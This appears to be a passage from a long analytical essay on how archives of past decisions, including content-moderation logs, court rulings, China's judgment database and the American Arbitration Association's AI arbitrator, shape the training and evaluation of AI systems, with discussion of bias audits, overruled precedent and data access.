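This is fairly weak evidence that a classifier takes on the outlook of whoever trains it, at least for gender. The raters were also not moderators, and nothing happened to the comments they called toxic. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because it gave them large, balanced groups, and they expected other divisions to matter more in practice. They also argue that no classifier can be neutral, because even if everyone agreed on the training labels, it would judge future speech by past standards, which communities sometimes change.

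### Testing commercial systems from outside

Outsiders can test a moderation system by sending it texts and recording what it flags. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services, two from Google (including Perspective) and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. In one test using 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 of them toxic, Google's other service flagged 385. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in the same collection, where most of the hate speech is indirect.

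The researchers also replaced words for minority groups with words for majority groups without changing the rest of each sentence. Most services gave higher hate scores to sentences that mentioned gay people, and several did so for Muslims and Jews. The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the companies may have changed their systems since.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, on channels that only the researchers could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of hateful messages. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed, it caught all of them. It also blocked 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people, and 98.5% at the strictest setting, although Twitch's guidelines allow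 such uses when the intent is clear.

These audits show that the systems make skewed errors, but not that past rulings caused them. Hartmann and colleagues suspect the training data, which is plausible. In one public collection they used, 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labeled hate speech, so a model trained on it could easily learn to treat the words themselves as signs of hate speech. But they couldn't inspect the services' own training data. Perspective's main toxicity score comes from paid raters, not the *Times* moderators, and Google merges the raters' answers into a single label. Twitch's Smart Detection feature does learn from moderators' actions, but Shukla and colleagues left it out because it would have required them to moderate messages by hand.

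To trace a skewed output to past rulings, an auditor would need those rulings or a company willing to retrain its system without them.

### The EU's record of moderation decisions

The European Union's public record of moderation rulings is far larger than Reddit's published logs. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post or an account must give the user a statement of reasons and send one to a public database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) explains that the database covers individual decisions day by day, while platforms' transparency reports give only periodic totals.

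Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analyzed 1.58 billion entries that the eight largest social media platforms filed between March and October 2024 to see whether the platforms had changed their moderation around that June's European elections. They found almost no sign of it. The clearest exception was a surge on LinkedIn in September, when the company acted against comments from mid-July and labeled them election misinformation. The researchers could interpret this surge because LinkedIn had used a specific category, but on average, platforms filed about 41% of their entries under one vague heading that covers everything from nudity to language restrictions.

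The platforms report on themselves, and some entries can't be right. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 entries for content it had supposedly moderated before anyone published it, though these were about 0.1% of its entries that day. X reported that humans made 99% of its decisions and did so with no delay, which Tessa and colleagues consider implausible.

The database omits the content itself for privacy reasons, so it can't be used to check whether a removal was justified. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of entries rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. They also found that the categories overlap. For example, age restrictions appear both under the protection of minors and under a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms, so two platforms can correctly file the same decision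 under different categories.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) compared the database's format with ten questions that a useful record of a decision should answer. The format has no place to say why a case was open to doubt or how to challenge the result. Of 25 real entries sampled from 25 platforms, 18 had no text explaining why the item broke the rule.

An auditor can use the database to study how much platforms say they restrict, how quickly, and on what stated grounds. It is no use for studying disagreement among moderators, because platforms only have to file a statement when they restrict something. If one reviewer approves a post and another then removes it, only the removal has to appear.

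### Is disagreement a mistake?

If moderators disagree because some of them make mistakes, the obvious remedy is to pool many opinions. If each moderator applies a shared rule correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 101 moderators would be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that moderators make no mistakes, but 60% of them think crude jokes belong in the community and 40% don't. The votes on a crude joke would look much the same as before. If one moderator chosen at random handles each joke, the minority's view prevails 40% of the time, but it never prevails once a model learns from majority labels. Averaging hurts the minority as it hurt the tenants with foreign names.

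A community might still prefer one consistent rule, since users can reasonably expect the same joke to get the same treatment every day. Someone has to decide what that rule is. The moderators could argue about crude jokes and vote on a rule, which they could later change. If a developer's software adopts the majority label instead, nobody may notice that there was anything to vote on.

There is good evidence that some disagreement is just error. In 93% of the Reddit disputes that went from a bot to a human, the human approved the content straight after the bot removed it, and few people would defend the ruling on "entrenched". Human moderators make hasty decisions too. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, notes that moderators at commercial contractors have seconds to decide each case and must memorize complex policies that change often.

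Disputes among human moderators are harder to classify. They are concentrated in trolling and harassment cases, which could mean that moderators value different things, or that they were guessing at a stranger's intentions without enough information. The men and women in the Wikipedia experiment disagreed a lot with others of their own gender, so any conflict of values there was mostly unrelated to gender.

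Institutions could learn more about why moderators disagree by showing them some of their old cases again without telling them. A moderator who rules differently the second time was probably unsure or careless, while one who gives the same answer for the same reason probably holds a different view from their colleagues. If moderators agree when given more time and the full thread, the original dispute probably came from an error. Researchers could also check whether the same moderators repeatedly disagree on the same kinds of case, since a moderation log shows who took each action.

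Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to correct the bots' obvious mistakes before training and to keep both answers when humans disagree. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. Developers have also built systems that let users choose whose labels count, which requires keeping a record of who gave each label.

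## Legal authority and frequency in court records

Courts can settle disagreements in a way that most moderation teams can't, because a higher court can overrule any number of earlier rulings at once.

Suppose a state's appeal courts rule forty times over sixty years that a landlord may keep the whole deposit of a tenant who leaves without notice, and then the state's supreme court abolishes this rule in a single ruling. The old rule no longer has any legal authority, even though 40 of the 41 rulings, or 98%, support it.

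A model trained on the outcomes of these cases would learn to favor the landlord. Retrieval isn't much safer. If a system fetches five of the 41 rulings at random, there is an 88% chance that it misses the supreme court's. Real searches aren't random, and a good one might rank that ruling first because it discusses the rule at length, but it might also rank an old ruling higher because the facts are closer to the new dispute. If courts apply the new rule five times a year, rulings under it will take eight years to match the old ones in number. It may take longer, because landlords who know they will lose have little reason to go to court.

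Forty consistent rulings that no court has questioned are still good evidence of what the law is. Someone who wants to know how judges behaved before the change should also count rulings, though the count can't show that the change happened.

### What a model needs besides the rulings

The model needs the date of each ruling, but the date alone isn't enough. If a trial judge applies the old deposit rule by mistake next year, that ruling will be the newest on file but won't bring the rule back. The model also needs each court's rank and a list of the courts it binds, since another state's supreme court may keep the old rule without affecting tenants here. It should also distinguish majority opinions from dissents, which have no binding force.

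Even with all of this, the model may lack information about whether the supreme court overruled the forty rulings or only distinguished them because the tenant was fleeing a violent partner. A citator, a service that records how later rulings have treated an earlier one, supplies this information. Ideally, it also covers changes made outside the courts. For example, a constitutional amendment undid *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans descended from enslaved people could not be citizens.

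The main American citators are Shepard's on LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their owners pay legal editors to read new opinions and put warning flags on the cases those opinions reject or limit. Studies from 2000 and 2018, cited in *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), found that the services missed or mislabeled a substantial portion of negative treatments, such as overruling or criticism.

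Developers without a citator may decide not to search case law at all. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that its developers considered a tool that would search all state and federal rulings, but worried that it would return ones that were no longer good law. The paper cites an estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The developers' tool instead searches defenders' own briefs and guidance, which include alerts about overturned cases.

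### Can models tell when a case has been overruled?

The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case-search site CourtListener, is using language models to build an open citator. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes a first test on about 1,000 Supreme Court opinions, 149 of which the Court had overruled. The models received the six sentences before and after each citation, along with whether they came from a majority opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more than 90% of the overruled opinions, but at least a fifth of the opinions it flagged had not been overruled. A false warning is better than a missed overruling because a lawyer can check it fairly quickly. The project postponed working out which courts can overrule which.

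Demir and Canbaz set a harder task. They gave four models passages from 239 later rulings and asked how each ruling had treated an earlier case, with five possible answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 79%, only 14 points more than it would have scored by always answering "limited or distinguished". It recognized 21 of the 30 cases that a later court had overruled or otherwise invalidated, or had described as such.

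Models have even more trouble with whole opinions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court decisions that had explicitly overruled earlier cases and asked them to name the overruled cases. Across 236 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. Some of the other answers named one overruled case but missed a second. When the researchers named the overruled case and asked GPT-5 only to confirm it, the model still wrongly answered "false" 55 times.

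GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882. Gemini's score fell much less, from 75% to 65%. The test included only 17 of the older decisions. Zhang and colleagues think the models learned mostly from modern legal writing. All the models in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

These tests gave the models the relevant text. Without it, a model has to rely on memory. In the *LegalCiteBench* tests, Chen and colleagues found that even the most cautious model gave a misleading answer 89% of the time, naming specific but mostly wrong cases instead of admitting it didn't know. The models were much better at checking citations they were given. Some lawyers evidently don't check the citations that AI gives them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors of this kind,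 1,264 of them from 2026.

Models that work from memory probably favor famous rulings, but it's less clear whether they would still choose a famous ruling over an obscure one with more authority if they were given both. A direct test would give a model a famous overruled case and the little-known case that overruled it, but none of these studies did this.

### Stricter than judges

Models seem better at following a precedent than at working out whether it is still valid. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, but professional judges had done the opposite.

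According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the researchers tried to make the model behave more like a judge, even telling it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then gave GPT-5 a case about which state's law governs a car accident, which 61 US federal judges had already decided. GPT-5 made no errors, as the experiment defined them, and did significantly better than the judges. The second study concerns applying legal rules in general and doesn't isolate precedent.

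The blog treats strictness as a weakness, because experienced judges can tell when following precedent would produce an injustice. Sympathy could also have distracted the judges, much as what the New York bail judges saw in court seems to have misled them. In either case, a strict model depends heavily on getting the right precedent. If it received one of the forty deposit rulings without a warning, it would presumably apply it. A judge who found the result harsh might look for a way around the ruling and discover that the rule was no longer in force.

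### Rulings that courts cite in order to reject

In a 1998 article on the canons of constitutional law, Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson distinguished the cases that students should study, those that educated citizens should know and those that any serious constitutional theory has to explain. Some rulings are famous because lawyers think they were wrong. Jamal Greene's *The Anticanon* (2011) discusses cases that lawyers learn as examples of how not to decide, such as *Dred Scott* and *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which upheld racial segregation in 1896. These rulings still influence the law, partly because lawyers accuse their opponents of repeating their mistakes.

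General pre-training probably handles the best-known of these cases well. Most modern texts that mention *Dred Scott* also condemn it, so frequent mention helps a model learn the condemnation along with the holding. By contrast, a system that ranks cases by how often other cases cite them counts each condemnation in a case's favor.

Less famous material is easier to misread. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) describes a system that looks for French rulings that rely on an article of law without citing it. Of its 66 false alarms, 37 came from passages that used the article's language, often in a party's claim or a contract, although the court hadn't applied the article. Some of these cases were hard, since human annotators had disagreed about 28 of the 37. But a model that mistakes a losing argument for the court's view will learn the opposite of what the court decided on that point.

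### Rulings about enslaved people

American courts decided thousands of disputes over enslaved people, many of them routine matters of inheritance, sale and debt. Later judges kept citing these rulings for general points of law, usually without mentioning slavery. In *The Precedential Weight of Slavery*, Simard (2023) calls these rulings slave cases and estimates that 18% of published American rulings are slave cases, cite one, or cite a ruling that cites one.

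He started from Jenny Wahl's earlier estimate of about 11,000 slave cases among 6.7 million published rulings. Using the Caselaw Access Project's citation data, he found 19,798 rulings exactly two citation steps away from a random sample of 200 of those cases. Scaling up to 11,000 cases gives just over a million rulings, or 16% of the total. The slave cases and the rulings that cite them directly add another 1.6%.

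This method counts some rulings more than once, because a later ruling can be two steps from several slave cases. The overcount can be large. For his comparison group, Simard sampled 200 of the 197,183 rulings of all kinds from before 1866 and found 27,794 rulings two steps from those. Scaling that up in the same way gives 27 million rulings, four times as many as exist.

The error is much smaller for 11,000 cases. If the overlaps were random, the 18% would fall to about 17%, though rulings from the same courts on the same subjects probably overlap more than they would at random. The number of slave cases was also too low, which pushes the estimate the other way. The Citing Slavery Project, which Simard directs, had identified more than 12,000 such cases by February 2025, according to The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025).

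A ruling two citation steps away from a slave case may have nothing to do with slavery. Simard notes that the data count a passing mention the same as a detailed discussion and don't record whether the later court agreed. A ruling may also cite a slave case on one point and become influential on another. The evidence is firmer that judges haven't avoided slave cases. Later rulings cited the slave cases in the sample 8.6 times on average, compared with 6.8 times for a general sample of rulings from southern states.

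A slave case can mislead lawyers even if no court has overruled it. *Citation, Slavery, and the Law as Choice* (Ziff, 2023) describes a family that sued North Carolina for the return of documents that an ancestor had lent the state in 1910. The state argued that it had become the owner when the ancestor died, and relied almost entirely on *Largent v. Berry*, an 1856 ruling. The property in *Largent* was an enslaved person, and the law at the time had special rules for parents who handed over enslaved people to their children. In 2012 the state's appeals court held that *Largent* did not apply to loans of property in general. The state's lawyers had known that *Largent* was about slavery and still misread it. A model that retrieved only the ruling's general remarks about loans would have even less chance of interpreting it correctly.

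Simard's earlier article, *Citing Slavery*, reported in 2020 that neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis flagged slave cases as questionable precedent. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, had arguably stripped some of these cases of legal force. The Bluebook, the standard American guide to legal citation, has since told authors to mark them with a note such as "enslaved party". Ziff argues that this rule binds only academic writers. According to MPR News' *Slave cases are still cited as good law across the U.S*, four judges had used the rule by June 2023, and Simard had begun lobbying the two databases for a warning symbol. The Daily Record's 2025 story mentions the Bluebook's change but none by the databases. It is unclear whether either has since added a symbol.

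Free collections may offer developers even less. The *CAP Metadata Feature Design Brief*, an undated proposal for the Caselaw Access Project, notes that users had to read through a case to learn whether it was a key slavery case or descended from one.

Some scholars object that the legal rule matters, not the dispute behind it. That seems right when later courts have good reasons for the rule. North Carolina courts still cite an 1836 ruling about two enslaved people for the rule that couples can't marry simply by living as husband and wife, but that rule holds whatever one thinks of the ruling. Simard asks judges to acknowledge that such cases are slave cases and consider whether they still make sense as precedent, not to stop citing them altogether. A flag on a case would prompt a lawyer, or a model, to check whether it does.

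Judges also tend to cite cases less as the cases get older. In Arkansas between 1950 and 2000, only about 1% of the cases that judges cited were more than a century old. An AI search tool that matches words and ignores dates could bring many of these old cases back into use.

### Should developers remove offensive rulings?

*Pile of Law* leaves offensive language in its court opinions. It argues that legal models must understand civil rights rulings such as *Loving v. Virginia*, which struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and that these rulings necessarily describe the unjust laws they address. It also leaves the language in because the rulings may still bind people, and so that other researchers can use the unfiltered text to build better filters.

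Four filters available at the time all rated a sentence in *Loving* that quotes the ban on interracial marriage as more toxic than a sentence in *Dred Scott* that denies citizenship to Black Americans. The *Loving* sentence scored 0.52 to 0.94, and the *Dred Scott* sentence scored 0.26 to 0.54. A developer who used these filters to discard whole documents could easily have removed *Loving* and kept *Dred Scott*.

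The team also saw reasons to remove more. It accepted that some opinions rely on precedents from discriminatory legal regimes, and that a model may absorb the attitudes along with the law. It also saw a case for filtering more strictly than courts do when a model reads only short passages. Some models of the time took in 512 tokens (word fragments) at once. If an offensive quotation filled most of that space, the model would learn it as though the judge had written it. Current models read far longer passages, so this argument is now weaker for training. It still matters for retrieval systems that split rulings into paragraphs, because a ruling may state an old rule in one paragraph and reject it in another.

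Removing offensive language would do little about the slave cases. Simard mentions an 1856 Kentucky ruling about a mortgage on enslaved people that uses the word "slaves" once in 23 pages. Removing every overruled case would be a mistake, since a model trained without *Plessy* would have trouble explaining the rulings that rejected it or warning a user who relied on it. It seems better to keep the old rulings and attach their current legal status, though that requires a reliable citator.

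### Facts written by the judge who decided the case

Citators are less helpful for systems that predict who will win. Researchers usually give these systems the facts as stated in published judgments, which judges write with the outcome in mind. Suppose a housing official refuses a late application and notes that the tenant "failed to explain the delay". The tenant's own letter might say that she was in the hospital. A model trained on officials' notes can learn to associate "failed to" with refusal, but the next tenant won't describe her case that way.

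*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. A language model was told to summarize the facts of each case without giving the result. Other models then used the summaries to predict whether each claim succeeded, failed or ended some other way. The best model had a macro-F1 (the measure used in the Reddit tests) of 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for two legal experts who saw the same summaries and about 0.3 for random guessing. Watson and colleagues say that every model beat the experts, but their figures put DeepSeek at 0.47 when it was given no examples.

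The summaries still revealed some outcomes. Annotators found revealing language in 26% of the test claims, and most models did better on those. The researchers then listed 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". A model given only these phrases scored 0.56, better than the experts. When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the best model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on such shortcuts when they are available, but also learn useful patterns without them.

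The evidence that models can predict outcomes without shortcuts is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek chose the 200 phrases by classifying whether each one revealed the outcome. A law professor reviewed a sample of these classifications and agreed with only 53% of them. One phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", may often just describe the type of claim. The list probably includes harmless phrases and misses revealing ones, which the retrained model could still use. Deleting phrases also doesn't undo the judge's choice of facts. If the judge believed the employee, the summary may present her account as fact.

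A better test would use documents from before the decision, such as the employee's claim form and the employer's response. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse with such documents. Part of that drop may be because early documents can lack information that the court considered later. Researchers can rarely check this for the UK tribunal because they have little access to its claim forms and responses.

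## Who controls the collections of past decisions

The researchers who tried to predict UK tribunal rulings had to rely on the judges' accounts of the facts because outsiders can see few of the claim forms. Whoever holds an institution's past decisions has power over what AI systems can learn from them. The holder can publish rulings or keep them private, select a few for others to follow, annotate them with summaries or warnings, and use licensing to control who may copy them and for what purpose.

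The head of the housing office might put all ten rulings on a website, tell staff to follow the best four, and write a note on the principle each one establishes. If the head then refuses to let a software company copy the notes, the company has to write its own. In larger systems, different bodies often hold these powers.

### Rulings that disappeared in China

In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court told courts nationwide to put most of their decisions on China Judgments Online, the public site that supplied the appeal judgments in *AppellateGen*. Courts had posted 141 million cases there by June 2023, according to *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* by Liebman, Stern and colleagues. By then uploads had fallen sharply. The court's own figures, translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023), show 19.2 million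 rulings published in 2020, 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million in 2023.

Chinese courts also took down rulings they had already published. Liebman and colleagues had a copy of all 42 million cases published between January 2014 and early September 2018, so they could see which criminal cases later disappeared. *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026), which summarizes that research, reports that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021.

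Liebman and colleagues found a mix of motives for the deletions, including concern for the courts' reputation at home and their relations with other party and state bodies, and fear of copycat crimes. News reports had mostly given a simpler explanation, that officials wanted to avoid foreign scrutiny. Liebman and colleagues also describe "sensitivity contagion", in which a few sensitive cases led officials to remove every case about certain crimes, even though most were routine.

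When officials remove a whole category of cases, as with New Hampshire's murder defendants, reweighting can't fill the gap because there are no rulings left to reweight. A company starting today can't get those cases from the site, though one that downloaded it in 2019 may still have them.

Finding out how much is missing is hard too, because China doesn't systematically publish caseloads for individual courts. Wu and Yang estimate them with a method that statisticians used in the Second World War to work out German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in order through the year. If the public site has k of a division's rulings and the highest case number among them is m, the estimated total is

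m + m/k − 1

For example, if the site has 60 criminal rulings from one court and the highest case number is 183, the estimate is about 185 cases, so roughly a third of the rulings are public. The formula assumes the court was equally likely to publish any of its cases. If the court held back everything it registered in December, the estimate would be too low. Still, when the research team checked its estimates against 110 known totals, the median error was only 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

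Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese courts published about 68% of their criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases (many of them disputes between citizens and government agencies) and 40% of civil cases. At these rates, a province that decided 900 civil cases and 100 criminal ones would publish 360 and 68, so criminal cases would make up 16% of the corpus instead of 10%. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published a much smaller share than those on the coast. The published shares also include cases for which the site shows only partial information, which is of little use for training a language model, so the usable shares are lower.

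### Why the court cut back

In December 2023 the Supreme People's Court defended the cutback on grounds of usability, privacy and security. It said that the site's documents had no keywords or summaries, and that judges struggled to find useful cases among rulings from more than 3,500 courts. It also said that, because of rulings online, some people who had been in disputes with employers were repeatedly turned down for other jobs, and companies had trouble getting loans. Some people, according to the court, had copied the rulings in bulk to make legal search tools and AI products, and some had used them for extortion.

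The privacy complaint is serious, and a developer who trains a model on someone's divorce ruling has no obvious answer to it. The court also had a point that many countries mainly publish higher-court rulings. In the Chicago employment cases described earlier, only about a fifth had an opinion that lawyers could find, so China was unusually open even when it published 40% of its civil cases.

The usability argument is much weaker. While the court was restricting the public site, it was building an internal database of judgments from every level of the court system, and it admitted that this database also lacked keywords and summaries. Poor search tools evidently didn't stop it from collecting rulings for its own use. He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued publicly that online publication must not go backwards, and other Tsinghua professors called for the court to renew open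 access.

Only court staff can use the internal database. The court plans to use it to make policy, detect false lawsuits and look for signs of corruption, such as lawyers who do suspiciously well before particular judges. Pekingnology's abridged translation doesn't mention training AI, but the database would be an obvious source of training data for the courts' own systems. If courts train a model on it, the losing party in a case could not find out which rulings the model had learned from, or check whether the public rulings supported the opposite result.

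By January 2026 many Chinese courts were replacing judges' names with "XXX" and hiding case numbers in the rulings they published. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reported that the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop after a public backlash. Researchers need case numbers to estimate how many cases are missing, and they need judges' names to compare lenient judges with strict ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. These details may seem trivial to a developer who only needs text.

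Uploads have partly recovered since 2024. China Judgments Online had more than 166 million rulings by July 2026, which implies an average net gain of about 8 million a year since June 2023. Wu and Yang don't yet know whether the recovery has reached every region and type of case.

### 4,338 cases that judges must search

The Supreme People's Court also selects cases for lower courts to consult. In February 2024 it launched the People's Court Case Database, which is open to the public. According to Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, the database had 4,338 edited cases that December, compared with well over 100 million rulings on China Judgments Online.

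Courts, universities and members of the public can recommend a case. Judges in the relevant division of the Supreme People's Court then discuss whether the ruling applies the law properly, reasons well and has the right "value orientation". One of the court's leaders must approve the case, and the court's Research Office reviews it with the help of experts. The court can later update or delete a case that is no longer appropriate.

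Judges looking for similar earlier cases must search this database. They can't use its ordinary "reference" cases as the legal basis for a judgment, but they can draw on them in their reasoning, apparently without citing them. Courts also consider judges' use of the database in performance reviews. A party may therefore lose partly because of a reference case that the judgment never mentions.

Finder asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges about the database. They found it helpful, but several said it had too few cases on each subject to allow a proper comparison. One complained that the summaries leave out too many facts and that the original rulings are hard to find without party names or case numbers. This also makes it hard for readers to check what the editors cut.

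Finder searched the full text for "sexual harassment" and got three cases. An AI system that retrieved cases from this database might have only those three to use. In the refund experiment, three closely matching cases were enough to reverse a model's borderline decision. The more abstract the summaries are, the less often a new dispute will closely match one. Still, whoever approves three cases on a subject has far more influence over such a system than a judge whose ruling is one of thousands on the public site.

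### An AI arbitrator trained on private awards

Private institutions can have even more control, because they don't have to publish their rulings. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers disputes outside the courts, announced an "AI arbitrator" in *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (September 2025). The system, which the association developed with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, was trained on more than 1,500 of the association's own construction awards and refined with expert-labelled examples.

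"Trained" may be a loose description. The association also says it uses a library of prompts, and in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* it says it uses retrieval and limits its models to "defined corpora". Past awards could therefore influence a new case through the model's weights, its instructions or the documents it retrieves. The association's public descriptions don't make clear how much each contributes.

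Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, the claimant files online and pays $2,500. If the other side agrees to use the system, both submit written arguments and evidence, and nobody testifies in person. The AI summarizes each side's submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries. The AI also picks a human arbitrator from the association's national roster. The association replaces the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

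According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the human arbitrator edits the AI's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them before the AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft before signing. The parties never see the analysis or the draft.

The association's page says that the AI doesn't decide cases on its own, but under the rules the parties consent to let it make "a preliminary decision". The two descriptions are compatible because no award is final until a person signs it. How much the past awards matter will depend on how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for feedback, and the arbitrator's pay comes out of the $2,500. Approving a draft is much less work than writing a new award, so arbitrators will probably approve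 many drafts with light edits. The association could publish how often arbitrators change the result, since it should have both the drafts and the final awards.

The AI arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association says on its website that the system resolves disputes 20–25% faster and at least 35% more cheaply. But it gave the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* in October 2025, before the system launched, and attributed them to early testing, so they were not originally based on finished arbitrations.

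### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the AI arbitrator's rules and the association's descriptions of how it works. A party can also request documents from its own case, unless the association considers them privileged or confidential. But the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in court. After the award, the parties can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical and calculation errors.

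Lack of access to the 1,500 awards is a bigger obstacle. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* points out that because awards are often confidential, training data drawn from them may be "incomplete, selective, or institutionally curated". With the awards, a researcher could count how often subcontractors beat general contractors, or check whether a few arbitrators wrote most of the decisions. They could also test whether companies that arbitrate repeatedly do better than those that arbitrate once, as Galanter would predict. But even the full set would leave out disputes that settled.

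Researchers might be able to test the system without seeing its training data. The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same analytical approach to predict an outcome from one party's submission. If the terms of use allow it, a researcher could submit the same dispute twice, changing only whether the claimant is a large or small contractor, much as Lighthouse Reports did with gender in Rotterdam. This could reveal a bias, but not whether it came from the awards, the prompts or the underlying language model.

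In 2026 the association extended the AI arbitrator from construction to commercial disputes. Its president, Bridget McCormack, had said in *Faster. Better. Smarter* that the next use would focus on another "meaty data set", an area "rich in precedent and complexity". Choosing an area with many past awards makes technical sense, but it also means that the association's existing records help determine who gets an AI arbitrator first. An industry that has often used arbitration will have many awards on record, whether or not they were fair or resemble the next dispute.

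The system handles only claims for money and can't be used for binding arbitration in California, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*. California has also moved closer to becoming the first state to forbid arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Such a law would have to settle whether an arbitrator who signs an AI's draft unchanged has delegated the decision.

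### Public rulings, private summaries

In the United States anyone may copy a court's opinion, but the notes that make it easy to find may belong to a company. Westlaw has about 28 million headnotes, which are short summaries its editors write of the points of law in an opinion. A headnote works much like a label for a developer, because it identifies what a long ruling decided.

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search engine, used some of these headnotes to train its system. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused to license its content to ROSS, which then got it through another company, LegalEase. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from the judicial opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026).

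In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. He also rejected its defense of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The ruling partly reversed his earlier decision. ROSS appealed, saying it had used only about 25,000 headnotes, or fewer than one in a thousand. It also objected that under the judge's reasoning anyone may copy a sentence from an opinion, but the same sentence is protected once an editor takes it out, according to Law360.

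At the June 2026 appeal hearing, ROSS's lawyer relied on a decision the same court had issued in April, according to the transcript in the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026). The Third Circuit still ruled against ROSS on September 29, holding that training a rival search tool on Westlaw's summaries was not fair use. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

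The ruling doesn't stop anyone from training a model on the opinions themselves. A competitor can also pay its own lawyers to summarize them, or have a language model do it and accept some errors. But Thomson Reuters keeps a large head start. It argued that ROSS had damaged an emerging market for licences to train AI, although it had refused to sell ROSS one. A company that wants to compete with Westlaw can't count on getting a licence, however much it is willing to pay.

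Thomson Reuters has a reasonable case too. It pays lawyers to read and summarize new opinions, and it would have less reason to do so if every competitor could copy the results. But these summaries, along with citator flags, affect how well people can use public law. A court that published its own summaries would weaken this private control, though it would then have more say over how others read its rulings.

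In the United Kingdom, even the rulings can come with conditions. The National Archives runs a free service called Find Case Law. Its standard licence lets people copy and republish judgments, but anyone who wants to analyze them in bulk by computer has to apply for a separate licence and explain the planned use. This lets a public body refuse a project that would, for example, profile individuals. It also lets the state decide which studies of its judges go ahead, and an independent researcher may find the application harder than a company with lawyers does.

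In Canada, most people read judgments on CanLII, a free site run by a nonprofit that the legal profession funds. Its terms forbid bulk downloading. In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a start-up with an AI legal research tool, alleging that the company had copied the site's collection without permission. As with ROSS, the dispute concerns a collection of public rulings and the work of organizing it. A developer could try to get the same judgments from each court separately, but would have to redo much of that work.

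### A shared store of banned files

Online platforms can share rulings with one another without publishing them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a shared database of digital fingerprints. When one member company decides that a video is terrorist content, it can add the video's fingerprint, and other members can then check uploads against it. Each company decides what to do with a match. The database works like Meta's media-matching banks, except that one company's ruling can lead to removals on other companies' sites.

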